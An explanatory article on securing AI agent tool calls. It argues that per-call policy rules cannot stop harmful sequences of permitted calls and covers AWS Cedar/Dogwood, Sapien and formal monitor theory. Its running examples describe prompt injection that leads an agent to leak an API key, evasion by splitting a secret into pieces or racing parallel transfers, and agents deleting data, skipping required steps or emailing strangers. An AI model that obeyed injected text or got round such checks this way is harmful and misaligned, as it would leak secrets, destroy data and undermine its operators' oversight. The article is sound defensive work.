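# Harm from sequences of individually permitted AI agent actions

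## What a per-call rule checks

An AI agent is a large language model that can use software functions, called tools, to do things like read a file, send an email or move money between accounts. Organisations that run agents often limit them with access rules, many of which judge each use of a tool by itself. Several steps that the rules individually allow can still add up to an outcome that the organisation meant to prevent. For example, an agent might read a file that contains a password and later post the password to a channel, although no rule forbade reading that file or writing to that channel.

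Where the gap comes from is easiest to see from the inputs that such a rule gets.

### From a proposed call to an executed one

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a policy engine of the same name, describes the loop in which an agent works. A control program, called the harness, gives the model the user's task and the history of tool calls and their results. The model then either produces the next call or ends the task. In the harder of the two benchmarks the paper uses, a task runs to dozens of turns.

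Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract between the application and the model. The model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, that contains a tool's name and arguments, such as the file path for a file-reading tool. Ordinary code outside the model, never the model itself, then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the loop repeats.

A tool call can therefore always be checked after the model requests it and before it runs. A policy engine is software outside the model that does this, allowing or denying each proposed call. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, made one such engine generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). In that product, the agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which sends each one to the engine for a decision.

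In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS argues that a model can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits because its plan can't be trusted. A hostile text or a plain mistake can override an instruction in the prompt. Checks inside each tool's code hold up better, but an organisation with many tools ends up with security logic in many places, where nobody can easily review it all. AWS wants to keep human approval for critical operations, because people who must approve every call tire of it. A central checkpoint avoids these problems as long as the agent has no other route to its tools, since the policy engine governs only the traffic that passes through the gateway.

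### One rule, line by line

AWS's engine reads rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed. The standard example, from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, lets one named user issue small refunds. Here it is with the gateway's long address cut down and a comment above each condition:

```
permit (
  // who: any user with a valid login token
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
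  // which tool
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  // through which gateway
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"...refund-gateway"
)
when {
  // the token carries a username
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  // and that username is John
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  // and the proposed refund is below 500 dollars
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The first word, `permit`, gives the rule's effect; the alternative is `forbid`. The three lines in round brackets set its scope, and the part after `when` adds conditions. The rule applies only if every line holds. If it doesn't apply, another `permit` rule may still allow the call, but if none does, Cedar denies it by default. A single matching `forbid` rule overrides all matching `permit` rules. A rule's result never depends on another rule's result.

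The example contains a small error. AWS states the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but the code uses a strict less-than sign, so the engine would deny a refund of exactly $500.

AWS's *Policy Overview* shows how one call is checked against a nearly identical rule, in which the permitted username is "refund-agent". The model proposes a refund of $450 on order 12345. The gateway uses this proposal to assemble a request with four parts.

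| Part of the request | Value in the example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Principal: who is asking | user-123, username "refund-agent" | the caller's login token |
| Action: which tool | the refund tool | the model's tool call |
| Resource: which gateway | the refund gateway | the gateway itself |
| Context: the arguments | order 12345, amount 450 | the model's tool call |

Every condition holds, so the engine allows the call. The last column matters for security because the caller's identity comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, while the model writes the arguments, which may be wrong or hostile. A per-call rule works well for keeping these arguments within fixed bounds. If the model writes a refund amount of $5,000, for whatever reason, the rule doesn't apply and no refund is issued.

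### What the rule has no access to

The four parts in the table are nearly everything a plain Cedar rule can use in this product. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the context contains only the input parameters of the proposed call. Only guardrails, which are separate checks on content, can use a tool's output. According to AWS's newer *Policy authoring guide*, a plain rule can also use the current time, so an administrator can forbid refunds at night, but the time of day doesn't show what the agent has done. AWS states in *Temporal policies* that standard Cedar policies are stateless and consider only the current request.

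Under the refund rule, John's agent can refund $450 on order 12345 and then do it again a minute later. The second request has the same four parts as the first, so the engine allows it too. The arguments include the order number, but the rule has no record of earlier refunds to compare it with.

A Cedar rule evaluates whatever its host puts into the request, and a host can include some history, so the language is only partly responsible for this limitation. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* shows that Strands Agents, another framework for building agents, adds a field with metadata about the session's calls. A rule that reads such a field is no longer a per-call rule in the sense used here, because its verdict depends on more than the caller, the tool and the arguments. AWS chose instead to extend the language with a successor named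 Dogwood.

Rules that ignore earlier actions worked well enough for a long time because, in conventional software, programmers fix the order of the steps in advance. For example, the code that pays an invoice runs after the code that looks it up. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that before agents, access controls could treat each action as an independent event and leave the sequence to the application. An agent chooses the tools, the arguments and the order while it runs, so the surrounding program no longer guarantees the sequence.

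### What the design buys

A rule that ignores history has advantages that anyone proposing to add memory has to weigh against the gain. The main one is that identical requests always get identical decisions (counting the time as part of the request when a rule reads the clock). A tester can find out how the refund rule treats a $750 refund by sending one, and AWS includes that call in its sample code with a note that the engine should deny it. When there is a complaint, the logged request and the text of the rule are enough to explain the engine's decision, so nobody needs to reconstruct what else the agent did that day. An administrator can also run the engine in a mode that only logs its decisions, and look for wrong denials before turning on enforcement.

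AWS designed Cedar without loops or stateful operations, so a program can translate a set of rules into mathematical formulas and reason about every possible request at once. Testing single requests covers only the ones somebody thought of. The analysis finds rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers, and rules that allow everything by accident. It can also compare two versions of a rule set. In one of AWS's examples, an administrator adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. The edit loosens the rule, though it appears to tighten it. An order for 73 units of a limited-edition product, which the old version blocked, now passes. Running the analysis before the new version goes live shows that it is more permissive.

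The same property lets the gateway hide tools. If the rules would deny this caller a tool regardless of the arguments, the gateway leaves the tool off the list it sends to the agent, so the model has no tool of that name to call.

### Three running examples

The sections that follow return to three cases. In each, an administrator has written sensible per-call rules and every call satisfies them.

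In example A, an agent that helps a software team leaks a secret. It may read configuration files, which it needs to diagnose faults, and may post to the team's shared channel, where it reports. One of the files holds an API key, a secret string that gives whoever has it access to a paid or private service. The agent reads the file and later posts a message that contains the key. This breaks the principle, stated in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. The rules grant both permissions separately and don't restrict the combination. A rule on posting could search the message for text that resembles a key, but AWS's version of Cedar can match patterns only with simple wildcards, and a key that the agent has split up or re-encoded would get past most patterns anyway.

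In example B, the harm comes from the total number of records deleted. An agent may delete up to 100 records per call from a customer database, a cap the administrator chose to limit the damage from one bad call. The agent makes 500 calls of 100 records each and deletes 50,000. AWS describes a similar financial case, in which a runaway agent executes dozens of trades in a loop while nothing adds up the total exposure.

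Example C, a payment to the wrong place, comes directly from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*. An agent has one tool that looks up a customer's account and another that transfers money. The lookup returns an account number, but the agent calls the transfer tool with a different number that no earlier lookup returned. A per-call rule can cap the amount and restrict which account the money leaves. It can't check the destination against the lookup, because the lookup's result is not part of the transfer request. A fixed list of approved accounts would help only if the administrator knew all the recipients beforehand. Tiffany and colleagues use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week" to illustrate that this is often impossible, because the right recipient and amount become known only after the agent has read the transaction history.

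These examples are realistic. Tiffany and colleagues cite incidents in which agents emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases. The security company Gray Swan runs a recurring public contest in which people attack frontier models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the goals set for attackers include exfiltrating private data, destroying data and causing unintended financial transactions, which closely match the three examples.

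*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that tighter per-call rules can't prevent such cases in general, because access control rules out categories of action, not sequences of them. The next section gives the proof.

### How an agent comes to make these calls

The best-known cause is prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. In example A, a comment inside the configuration file might tell the agent to post the file's contents to the channel "for debugging". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, contrasts this with a similar attack on databases, which engineers fixed by making the database treat user input strictly as data. Language models have no such separation because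 they predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both instructions and data. The NCSC thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were deliberate attacks, so the figures don't estimate how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary use. But even the lowest rate means one success in about 200 attempts, and an attacker who can send emails can usually send that many.

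An agent can also cause this kind of harm without an attacker. Over a long task it may drift from its goal, misread a result or improvise. Tiffany and colleagues mention a browsing agent that got a "not found" message during a search, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. In AWS's version of example C, the model hallucinates the account number, producing a plausible one with no basis in anything it has read. Example B could happen if an agent misreads a date filter while clearing out old records and continues until no records are left.

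An employee who wants to leak the API key can also tell the agent to post it. Tiffany and colleagues deliberately leave harmful requests like this to other safeguards, such as the model's training to refuse them.

A per-call rule gets the same request whether the user, an attacker's email or a misread filter prompted the call. The login token belongs to the same user, and the tool and arguments are the same. A rule that blocks the call therefore blocks it whatever the cause, and nobody has to detect the injection first. But it also blocks the call when the user has a good reason for it. An administrator who is closing down an old product may well want to delete 50,000 records, and the 500 requests that do this can be identical, field by field, to the 500 that wreck somebody else's database.

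## Why permitted steps can add up to a forbidden outcome

A per-call rule allows some calls and denies the rest. Let $S$ be the set of calls it allows, where two calls count as different if they differ in the caller, the tool or any argument. Because the verdict on a call does not depend on earlier calls, the rule allows every finite sequence of calls from $S$, in any order and with any amount of repetition. This set of sequences is usually written $S^*$.

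In example A, the agent that helps a software team, $S$ contains reading the configuration file and posting to the shared channel. $S^*$ then contains the read followed by the post. The administrator can take the read or the post out of $S$, but the agent needs both for its work. If both stay in, the rule permits the leak. (A rule that searches the text of each post complicates this a little, and comes up below.)

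### The general result

The same reasoning covers any policy. Let $P$ be the set of all traces that an administrator would permit. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, defines a policy in this way, as a set of finite sequences of events. For policies that a monitor enforces while a program runs, he also requires that if a sequence is in $P$, so is every shorter sequence that it starts with. Otherwise the monitor would have to let a run pass through a forbidden stage because later steps might make the whole sequence permissible.

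A per-call rule exactly enforces $P$ if it allows every trace in $P$ and no others. This is possible only if $P$ contains every sequence made up of calls that $P$ allows as one-call traces, and no other sequences.

Suppose a rule with allowed set $S$ enforces $P$ exactly. The rule allows a trace exactly when every call in it is in $S$, so $P = S^*$. The one-call traces in $S^*$ are the members of $S$, so $S$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows on their own, and $P$ consists of all sequences of those calls. Conversely, if $P$ has this form, a rule that allows exactly the calls in $S$ enforces it. The proof doesn't use the calls' results because the rule's verdict doesn't depend on them.

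A policy can fail this test in two ways. It may permit each of several calls on its own but forbid a sequence of them, as "never post after reading the key" does. Any per-call rule that allows those calls then also allows the forbidden sequence. Or the policy may permit a call only after some other call, such as a transfer only after a lookup. A transfer alone is then not in $P$, so a rule that allows only the calls $P$ permits on their own blocks every transfer, including those that follow a lookup.

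Adding more per-call rules doesn't solve the problem. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a paper on what software monitors can enforce, Schneider points out that several monitors working together enforce the conjunction of their policies. A trace therefore passes two per-call rules if every call in it is in both allowed sets, so the two rules are equivalent to a single per-call rule that allows only the overlap. An administrator who adds a hundred rules ends up with a smaller $S$, but any sequence of calls from $S$ is still permitted.

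The proof doesn't show that an agent will ever produce the bad sequence. $S^*$ includes sequences that no sensible agent would produce, such as reading one file a million times. A well-behaved agent may produce only harmless sequences for years, but that would be because of its training, since the rule also permits the harmful ones.

### Combination, quantity and missing steps

In example A, the harm comes from a combination of different calls, and their order matters. If the agent posts before it has read the file, the post can't contain the key. Consultancies had rules for such cases long before there were AI agents. Under the Chinese Wall policy, which Fong discusses, a consultant may start with any company's files, but may not then open the files of a competitor in the same industry.

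In example B, the mass deletion, the harm comes from the total number of records deleted. The calls can be identical, and their order doesn't matter. Suppose the administrator wants the agent to delete no more than 1,000 records in total. With the cap of 100 records per call, the eleventh full-size call exceeds that limit. A cap of 10 postpones this to the 101st call, and a cap of one to the 1,001st. Any cap above zero eventually lets the agent exceed the limit, because the rule doesn't restrict the number of calls. A lower cap slows the agent down, which gives anyone monitoring it more time to step in.

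Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a case of this kind in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, worked on a calendar task in which the user had consented to only a limited total amount of disclosure, and each disclosure was permissible by itself. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs, which is no measurable improvement. A guard that kept a running total and denied disclosures beyond the limit reduced the number to zero and blocked none of the 120 control runs, in which nothing was wrong.

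The zero is nearly guaranteed, because this guard enforces the limit that the test measures, and Pandey and colleagues don't claim much more for it. The result for the guard that checks each action against the purpose of the task is more informative. Such checks are a sensible precaution, but the excess didn't show in any single action. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so how often the gap leads to harm depends heavily on the model.

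In example C, the payment to the wrong account, a call is wrong because an earlier step is missing or doesn't match it. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with the same structure, in which an agent processes dashcam video for the planning software of a self-driving car. One tool estimates how the camera itself moved, and another uses this estimate to mark moving objects, such as pedestrians. The specification requires the agent to validate the estimate before any other tool uses it, but the agent skipped this step. Every call was authorised and well formed, and the final output passed its format check, even though it relied on an unvalidated estimate. Someone who checked the log one call at a time would find nothing wrong, because the violation is a missing call.

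Whether example C is composed harm at all is debatable. The transfer would send money to the wrong account even if the agent had made no other call. The lookup only provides evidence about which account is right, and other evidence would do as well. By contrast, reading the key contributes to a leak, and the first ten deletions count toward the limit that the eleventh breaks. A bank could catch the error in example C by comparing the payee's name with the account number, without any record of the agent's earlier actions.

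On a strict definition, then, example C is a single harmful call that looks harmless. The distinction matters less to someone writing rules, because a per-call rule still can't catch the error without an outside source like the bank's. In other cases, the missing step is the only thing wrong. For example, if an airline's agent books a flight without asking the customer, the booking is wrong even if the flight is a good one.

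### One call, two correct verdicts

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, derive a formal limit from the airline case. The agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before it books. Two conversations can lead to the same booking call, with the same flight, passenger and price, when the customer has confirmed in one but not the other. A checker should allow the call in the first case and deny it in the second. But a checker whose only input is the call gives the same verdict both times, so it is wrong once. This holds for any such checker, from a two-line rule to the most capable language model, because no amount of computation can recover information missing from the input.

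Kang and colleagues also work out how much accuracy is lost. Let $h$ be the history, $c$ the pending call, and $p(h,c)$ the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. A checker without history gives each call a score between 0 and 1. Its error is the squared difference between the score and the truth, which is 1 if the call complies and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest average error that such a checker can reach is

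$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h,c)\,(1-p(h,c))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(h,c) \mid c)\big].$$

The left term is the uncertainty that remains even when the checker has the full history. The right term is the uncertainty added by leaving the history out. It measures how much the probability of compliance varies among histories that lead to the same call.

Suppose that 80% of identical booking calls follow a confirmation and 20% don't. A checker with access to the history can reach zero error. A checker without it does best by giving every call a score of 0.8, which leaves an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If it has to answer yes or no, it can allow every call and be wrong about 20% of them, or deny every call and be wrong about 80%.

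Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a standard result about prediction. It applies only where different histories lead to the same call. A checker with the history has the relevant information but may still get the verdict wrong.

Kang and colleagues studied the rulebook of a simulated airline in τ²-bench, a set of test tasks for customer service agents. They found that for 29 of its 43 requirements, whether they are met depends on the conversation or on earlier tool calls. This is their own count on one invented rulebook, and the rules for a coding agent may well differ, but it suggests that rules that depend on history are the normal case in customer service. Most of the airline's requirements concern what the agent and the customer said to each other. A record of tool calls doesn't contain this, so even a history-aware policy would miss it unless the application logged the customer's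 confirmation as an event.

### Whether a better check of the single call would be enough

A rule that checks each call's arguments more closely can prevent harm that is visible in those arguments. The proof treats posts with different texts as different calls, so an administrator could in principle exclude from $S$ every message that reveals the key. This is feasible if the key appears word for word and the rule's author knows it.

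But splitting up the key defeats this check too. If the agent posts one character at a time, each message is harmless. Unless the administrator wants to forbid all one-character messages, $P$ permits each one individually, and the proof applies again to the pieces. Checking arguments is even less useful in example B, because no deletion request contains the total. In example C the account number is visible, but it looks like any other account number.

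Checking live data is a better idea. Before allowing a deletion, the policy engine could count the rows in the table and deny the call if fewer than 90% of this morning's rows are left. This check would stop example B, and it looks like a per-call rule because it keeps no log of the agent's calls. But it is history-aware in the sense used here, because the row count reflects earlier deletions, so the same call can be allowed at first and denied later. A bank does something similar when it declines a payment because the balance is too low, since the balance summarizes all earlier payments and deposits.

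Some guards that appear to judge only the call also rely on live data. Kang and colleagues compared their system with ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code that receives only the arguments of the call. On tasks that required the agent to change something, ToolGuard's code made seven to ten read-only calls per simulated conversation, in addition to the agent's.

Live data reflects only the actions that changed a resource. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the read in example A leaves no trace unless the file system logs reads. A customer's "yes" doesn't change any row in the booking database. Live data also combines the effects of everyone's actions. If a colleague adds 20,000 records while the agent deletes 20,000, the row count ends up where it started.

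The rule in example C can stay per-call. The lookup tool could return each account number with a cryptographic signature, and the transfer rule could require a valid signature for the destination. The agent can't forge a signature, so the call itself would contain proof that some lookup returned that number. This requires changes to the tools, and it doesn't limit the number of transfers, because the agent can reuse the same signed number 500 times unless something keeps count.

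### What a monitor with the full history still can't enforce

Memory removes the limit in the proof above, but others remain. Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break the policy. He found that it can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for policies which require that some bad thing never happens. Such a policy meets three conditions:

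- It judges each run by itself, without reference to what the program might have done in other runs.
- Once a run has broken it, no later step can repair the run.
- Every run that breaks it does so after a finite number of steps, so there is a point at which the monitor can act.

The rules needed in the running examples can all take this form. A specific call breaks each rule (the post containing the key, the deletion that crosses the limit, or the mismatched transfer), and a monitor with the right records can deny that call. One of Schneider's examples, a policy that forbids a program to send anything after it has read a file, is close to example A. A monitor enforcing this policy needs to record only whether a read has happened, but it also blocks every harmless message after the read.

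Policy engines for agents normally deny one call and let the agent carry on, while Schneider's monitor ends the run. But according to Schneider, adding monitors that notify the program of the violation, so that it can try another step, doesn't enlarge the set of policies that monitors can enforce.

A promise that something will eventually happen is not a safety property. Schneider's example is a seller who has to provide a service once the customer has paid. After the payment, a monitor can block anything else the seller tries to do, but it can't make the seller provide the service. However long the customer has waited, the service might still come, so the record never proves that the seller has broken the promise.

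An administrator may want an agent to delete its temporary copies of customer data after each task. The policy engine can deny all other calls until the agent deletes the copies, but the agent may stop without deleting them. Tiffany and colleagues accept this limit for their engine, Sapien, which has no call to deny if injected text persuades the agent to give up on its task. Li and colleagues' system waits until the run ends to check requirements that depend on a later step. It can then report that the step is missing, but blocking a call no longer helps.

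A deadline turns such a promise into a safety property, because once the deadline has passed, the record shows whether the promise was kept. But a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit.

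*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. For example, a policy engine can prevent an agent's tool calls, but it can't prevent a stranger from emailing the agent. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, also considers enforcers that can cause actions. In its example, an enforcer can shut a building's doors and keep them shut, but can't control who knocks. Unlike an engine that only blocks calls, one that can cause actions could delete the temporary copies when the deadline arrived.

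A policy that must judge each run by itself cannot express some rules about secrets. Pandey and colleagues use the example of an assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run, the same slots are free, but the busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but together they show that the choice depended on the secret, so somebody who knew the assistant's habits could learn something from the choice.

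Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches no violations of this kind. A run can't differ from itself, so every run taken alone satisfies the rule that offers must not depend on the reason. A monitor without false alarms therefore has to pass every run, however complete its record.

A designer can accept false alarms, for instance by blocking all messages once the assistant has read why a slot is busy. Schneider had already observed that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy. The designer can also compare runs, either live or in a later audit. A third option is to give the assistant only the free and busy times, but then it can't use the reasons in its work.

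It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. Pandey and colleagues ran 80 episodes of the scheduling task with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no sign that its offers depended on the hidden reason. With 95% confidence, this puts the rate of such dependence below about 4%, though only for one model on one synthetic task. In example A, the text of the key reaches the channel, so a single trace can contain evidence of the leak. If a hijacked agent instead signalled the key through its choice among harmless messages, the trace might look entirely normal.

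## How a policy remembers earlier calls

To stop the leak in example A, a policy engine must store one bit, which records whether the agent has read the file that contains the API key. Computer scientists describe such a policy as an automaton, a machine that is always in one of several states (two in example A) and changes state as events arrive.

| State | Read the file | Post to the channel | Any other call |
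|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (the start) | allow, then switch to Exposed | allow | allow |
| Exposed | allow | deny | allow |

The verdict depends on both the call and the current state. If the agent posts a message at 9:00, reads the file at 9:05 and tries the same post again at 9:10, the engine allows the first post and denies the second. With $p$ for a post, $r$ for a read of the file and $o$ for any other call, the automaton allows the traces of the form

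$$(p \mid o)^*\,(r \mid o)^*,$$

which means any mix of posts and other calls, followed by any mix of reads and other calls. A per-call rule is an automaton with only one state. It can't switch to anything after the read, so it allows every sequence in $S^*$.

The engine can switch states when it allows the read or when the file's contents come back. If it switches when it allows the read, it also blocks posts after a read that failed. Waiting for the contents avoids this and is still safe, because a post that the model wrote before it received the file can't contain the key. But the engine then has to record the result before the model receives it.

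Either way, this policy blocks too much. The agent in example A reads configuration files to diagnose faults and then posts its findings in the channel, so the policy blocks those posts. An administrator could limit the trigger to the one file with the key, or let a person approve posts in the Exposed state. Tracking the key itself, not just whether the agent has read a file, requires data labels, which are a different kind of memory.

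### Older rules with memory

Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary proposed this kind of rule for downloaded programs in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (1998). Web browsers had begun to run small programs from strangers' sites, and the usual checks were based on where a program came from or who had signed it. Edjlali and colleagues added a record of what the program had done so far. A program could read local files as long as it had not opened a network connection, and could open a connection as long as it had not read local files. Each permission is harmless without the other, so the user can leave both available until the program uses one, instead of deciding in advance which one it needs.

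The Chinese Wall policy for consultants, which Brewer and Nash published in 1989, applies the same principle. A consultant who has read one bank's files may still open an oil company's files, but not another bank's. The engine has to record which company the consultant chose in each industry. With two banks and three oil companies, each consultant can be in 3 × 4 = 12 states, counting "none yet" as an option in each industry.

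Brewer and Nash noticed that keeping a separate history for each person isn't enough to protect secrets from competitors. Suppose Alice has read the files of Bank A and Oil Company A, and Bob has read those of Bank A and Oil Company B. If Alice copies a secret from Oil Company A into Bank A's files, Bob can read it there, although neither has opened the files of two competing companies. Their policy therefore also bars anyone who can read one company's confidential data from writing to another company's files. Two agents that share a folder can pass information in the same way if a policy restricts only reading.

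### The same idea in logic

A table of states gets hard to read once a policy covers many objects. Past-time temporal logic expresses the same kind of rule as a formula. It extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to earlier points in the trace. For example, an administrator may require that every destructive action on an object needs an earlier approval for that object:

$$\Box\,\big(\mathrm{destroy}(x) \Rightarrow \Diamond^{-}\,\mathrm{approve}(x)\big)$$

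The box means "always", the arrow means "only if", and the diamond with the minus sign means "at some earlier point". The variable $x$ stands for any object, but it must be the same object on both sides of the arrow. If a person has approved deleting the table of old orders, the agent may delete that table but not the table of customers. Without the variable, one approval would permit the agent to delete any object.

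Li and colleagues write the missing validation step in their dashcam example as a formula of this form. Another rule in that example has no variable. It allows the agent to produce the mask of moving objects only after compensating for the camera's motion. The agent followed this rule but broke the one with the variable, because it never validated the particular estimate it used.

An engine can evaluate such a formula without searching the whole trace each time. "Approved at some earlier point" is true after a call if it was true before the call, or if the call was the approval. Tracking this for one object takes one bit of memory, and the formula is equivalent to a two-state automaton. For many objects, the engine keeps a list of the approved ones.

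*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses this connection between formulas and automata. Its system, ContrAgent, reduces each call to the results of a fixed list of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an argument matches a pattern. Because the number of possible combinations of results is finite, a standard method can turn any formula over these tests into an automaton. A separate store holds values that a rule needs later, such as the caller's identity, and a test can compare an argument with a stored value.

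ContrAgent also accepts rules that require a step to happen eventually, but like Li and colleagues' system, it can report a missing step only when the session ends.

Under the formula for destructive actions, an approval never expires, and the agent can use it any number of times. A practical policy language needs a way to limit how long an approval lasts and how many times the agent can use it.

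### Dogwood's record of events

AWS released Dogwood, its extension of Cedar, as open source around the end of July 2026. A Dogwood rule looks like a Cedar rule with an additional `when temporal` block for conditions on the session's history. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter evaluates each temporal condition against the history and puts the result in a field of the request, and Cedar then makes the decision. The temporal conditions are based on a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, where "metric" means that conditions can include time limits and "first-order" means that they can compare values such as account numbers.

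Each tool call can leave up to three kinds of events in the history.

| Event | When the engine records it | What it contains besides the caller, gateway and session |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | the engine has authorised the call | the arguments |
| `response` | the tool has returned successfully | the arguments and the result |
| `error` | the engine has denied the call, or the tool has failed | the arguments |

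The choice between them changes what a rule means. One of AWS's examples permits a balance lookup only if the agent has requested a transfer in the last five minutes. The rule checks for a `request` event, so a transfer that failed also satisfies it. Checking for a `request` event would be a serious mistake in a rule such as "log in before reading customer records", since a failed login would satisfy it.

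Checking for a `response` event is safer but may still not be enough, because a tool can run successfully and return a refusal. An AWS rule for selling shares handles this by requiring the approval tool's result to contain `approved: true`. The approval must also be from the last hour and for the same stock and number of shares.

A rule can also react to `error` events. One AWS example forbids transfers for three minutes after the engine denies a balance lookup, which slows down an agent that looks for another route after a refusal. But `error` events cover both denials and tool failures, so the rule as written would also block transfers after an ordinary fault in the lookup tool.

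Dogwood has two main operators for the order of events. `formerly within` is true if a matching event occurred within a given time, and `since within` is true if a condition has held ever since such an event. Both require a time limit of at most 24 hours. Dogwood can also count events and add up amounts.

The wall between reading files and opening connections requires two rules in Dogwood. In a similar example from AWS, one rule forbids a transfer for two minutes after a transaction history request, and the other forbids a history request for two minutes after a transfer. With only one of these rules, the agent could still do both in the other order. Unlike a consultant's wall, this restriction expires after the two minutes.

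### A transfer only to an account from a lookup

In example C, the agent pays an account number that no lookup returned. AWS's rule against this is below, with the gateway's address shortened and comments added.

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___transfer_funds",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"...my-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  // at some point in the last hour
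  formerly within 1h
  // a balance lookup succeeded
  AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___get_account_balance"::response{
    // through this gateway
    eventResource: resource,
    // and its result named the account this transfer would pay
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
  }
};
```

The last condition compares a field from an earlier result with an argument of the current call, which a per-call rule can't do. The administrator also needs a plain `permit` for the lookup. Otherwise the engine denies the lookup by default, records an `error` instead of a `response`, and never allows a transfer.

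| Calls in the session | Verdict on the transfer |
|---|---|
| transfer without an earlier lookup | deny |
| lookup returns an account, then transfer to that account | allow |
| lookup returns an account, then transfer to a different one | deny |

The transfer rule stops an agent from paying an account number that it made up, but it doesn't check that the agent looked up the right customer. If an injected instruction tells the agent to look up the attacker's account and then pay it, the payment meets every condition. The share-sale rule is stricter because it requires a decision about the particular sale, whereas the transfer rule accepts a balance lookup. The transfer rule also allows any number of payments to the same account for an hour after the lookup.

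### An approval that one transfer uses up

The second operator can limit an approval to a single use. In AWS's example, the balance lookup serves as the approval, and the condition for a transfer is:

```
when temporal {
  // no transfer has succeeded
  !AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___transfer_funds"::response{ eventResource: resource }
  // since an approval in the last hour
  since within 1h
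  AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___get_account_balance"::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

| Calls in the session | Verdict on the last transfer |
|---|---|
| approval, transfer | allow |
| approval, transfer, transfer | deny |
| approval, transfer, new approval, transfer | allow |

The rule has to check for transfers that have succeeded, not for requests. Dogwood includes the current request in the history when it evaluates a condition, so a rule that checked for requests would always match the current one and deny every transfer.

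But if an agent sends two transfers at the same moment after one approval, neither has a `response` yet, so the condition holds for both and the engine allows both. Agents often make calls in parallel, so this can happen without an attack. InfoQ reports that AWS warns of the same problem with spending caps.

The example also doesn't compare account numbers, so the agent may pay Ben after looking up Ann's account. Adding the rule from the previous example to fix this makes things worse, because both are `permit` rules and one matching `permit` is enough. The engine allows a payment to Ben under the single-use rule and a second payment to Ann under the account check, even though each payment fails the other rule.

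The two conditions have to be in the same rule. The simplest way is to add the account comparison to the approval in the single-use rule, so that each transfer needs a lookup of its own destination, with no other completed transfer in between. It is easy to put the conditions in separate rules by mistake, since adding a rule usually looks like adding a restriction.

### Sapien's policy for a single task

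An administrator writes a single set of Dogwood rules to cover every task the agent may get. Tiffany and colleagues, at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argue that fixed rules can't be strict enough for a general-purpose assistant, because sending money is right for one request and theft for another. Sapien therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task before the agent starts. That model gets the user's request and the tool documentation, but none of the emails or web pages the agent will read, so text planted in them can't influence the initial policy.

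A Sapien policy is a regular expression over tool calls, like the one for example A at the start of this section. It can put calls in sequence, offer a choice, allow repetition, or let the steps of two subtasks mix in any order. It can also store a call's result in a variable and check later arguments against it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", a policy might look like this, with invented names for the tools:

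```
list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(matches_invoice))
```

The dot means "then", and `@inv` stores the list of invoices. `matches_invoice` is a short Python function, also written by the model, that checks whether the amount appears in the stored list for Acme. The agent can't pay before reading the list, pay another vendor, or make up an amount.

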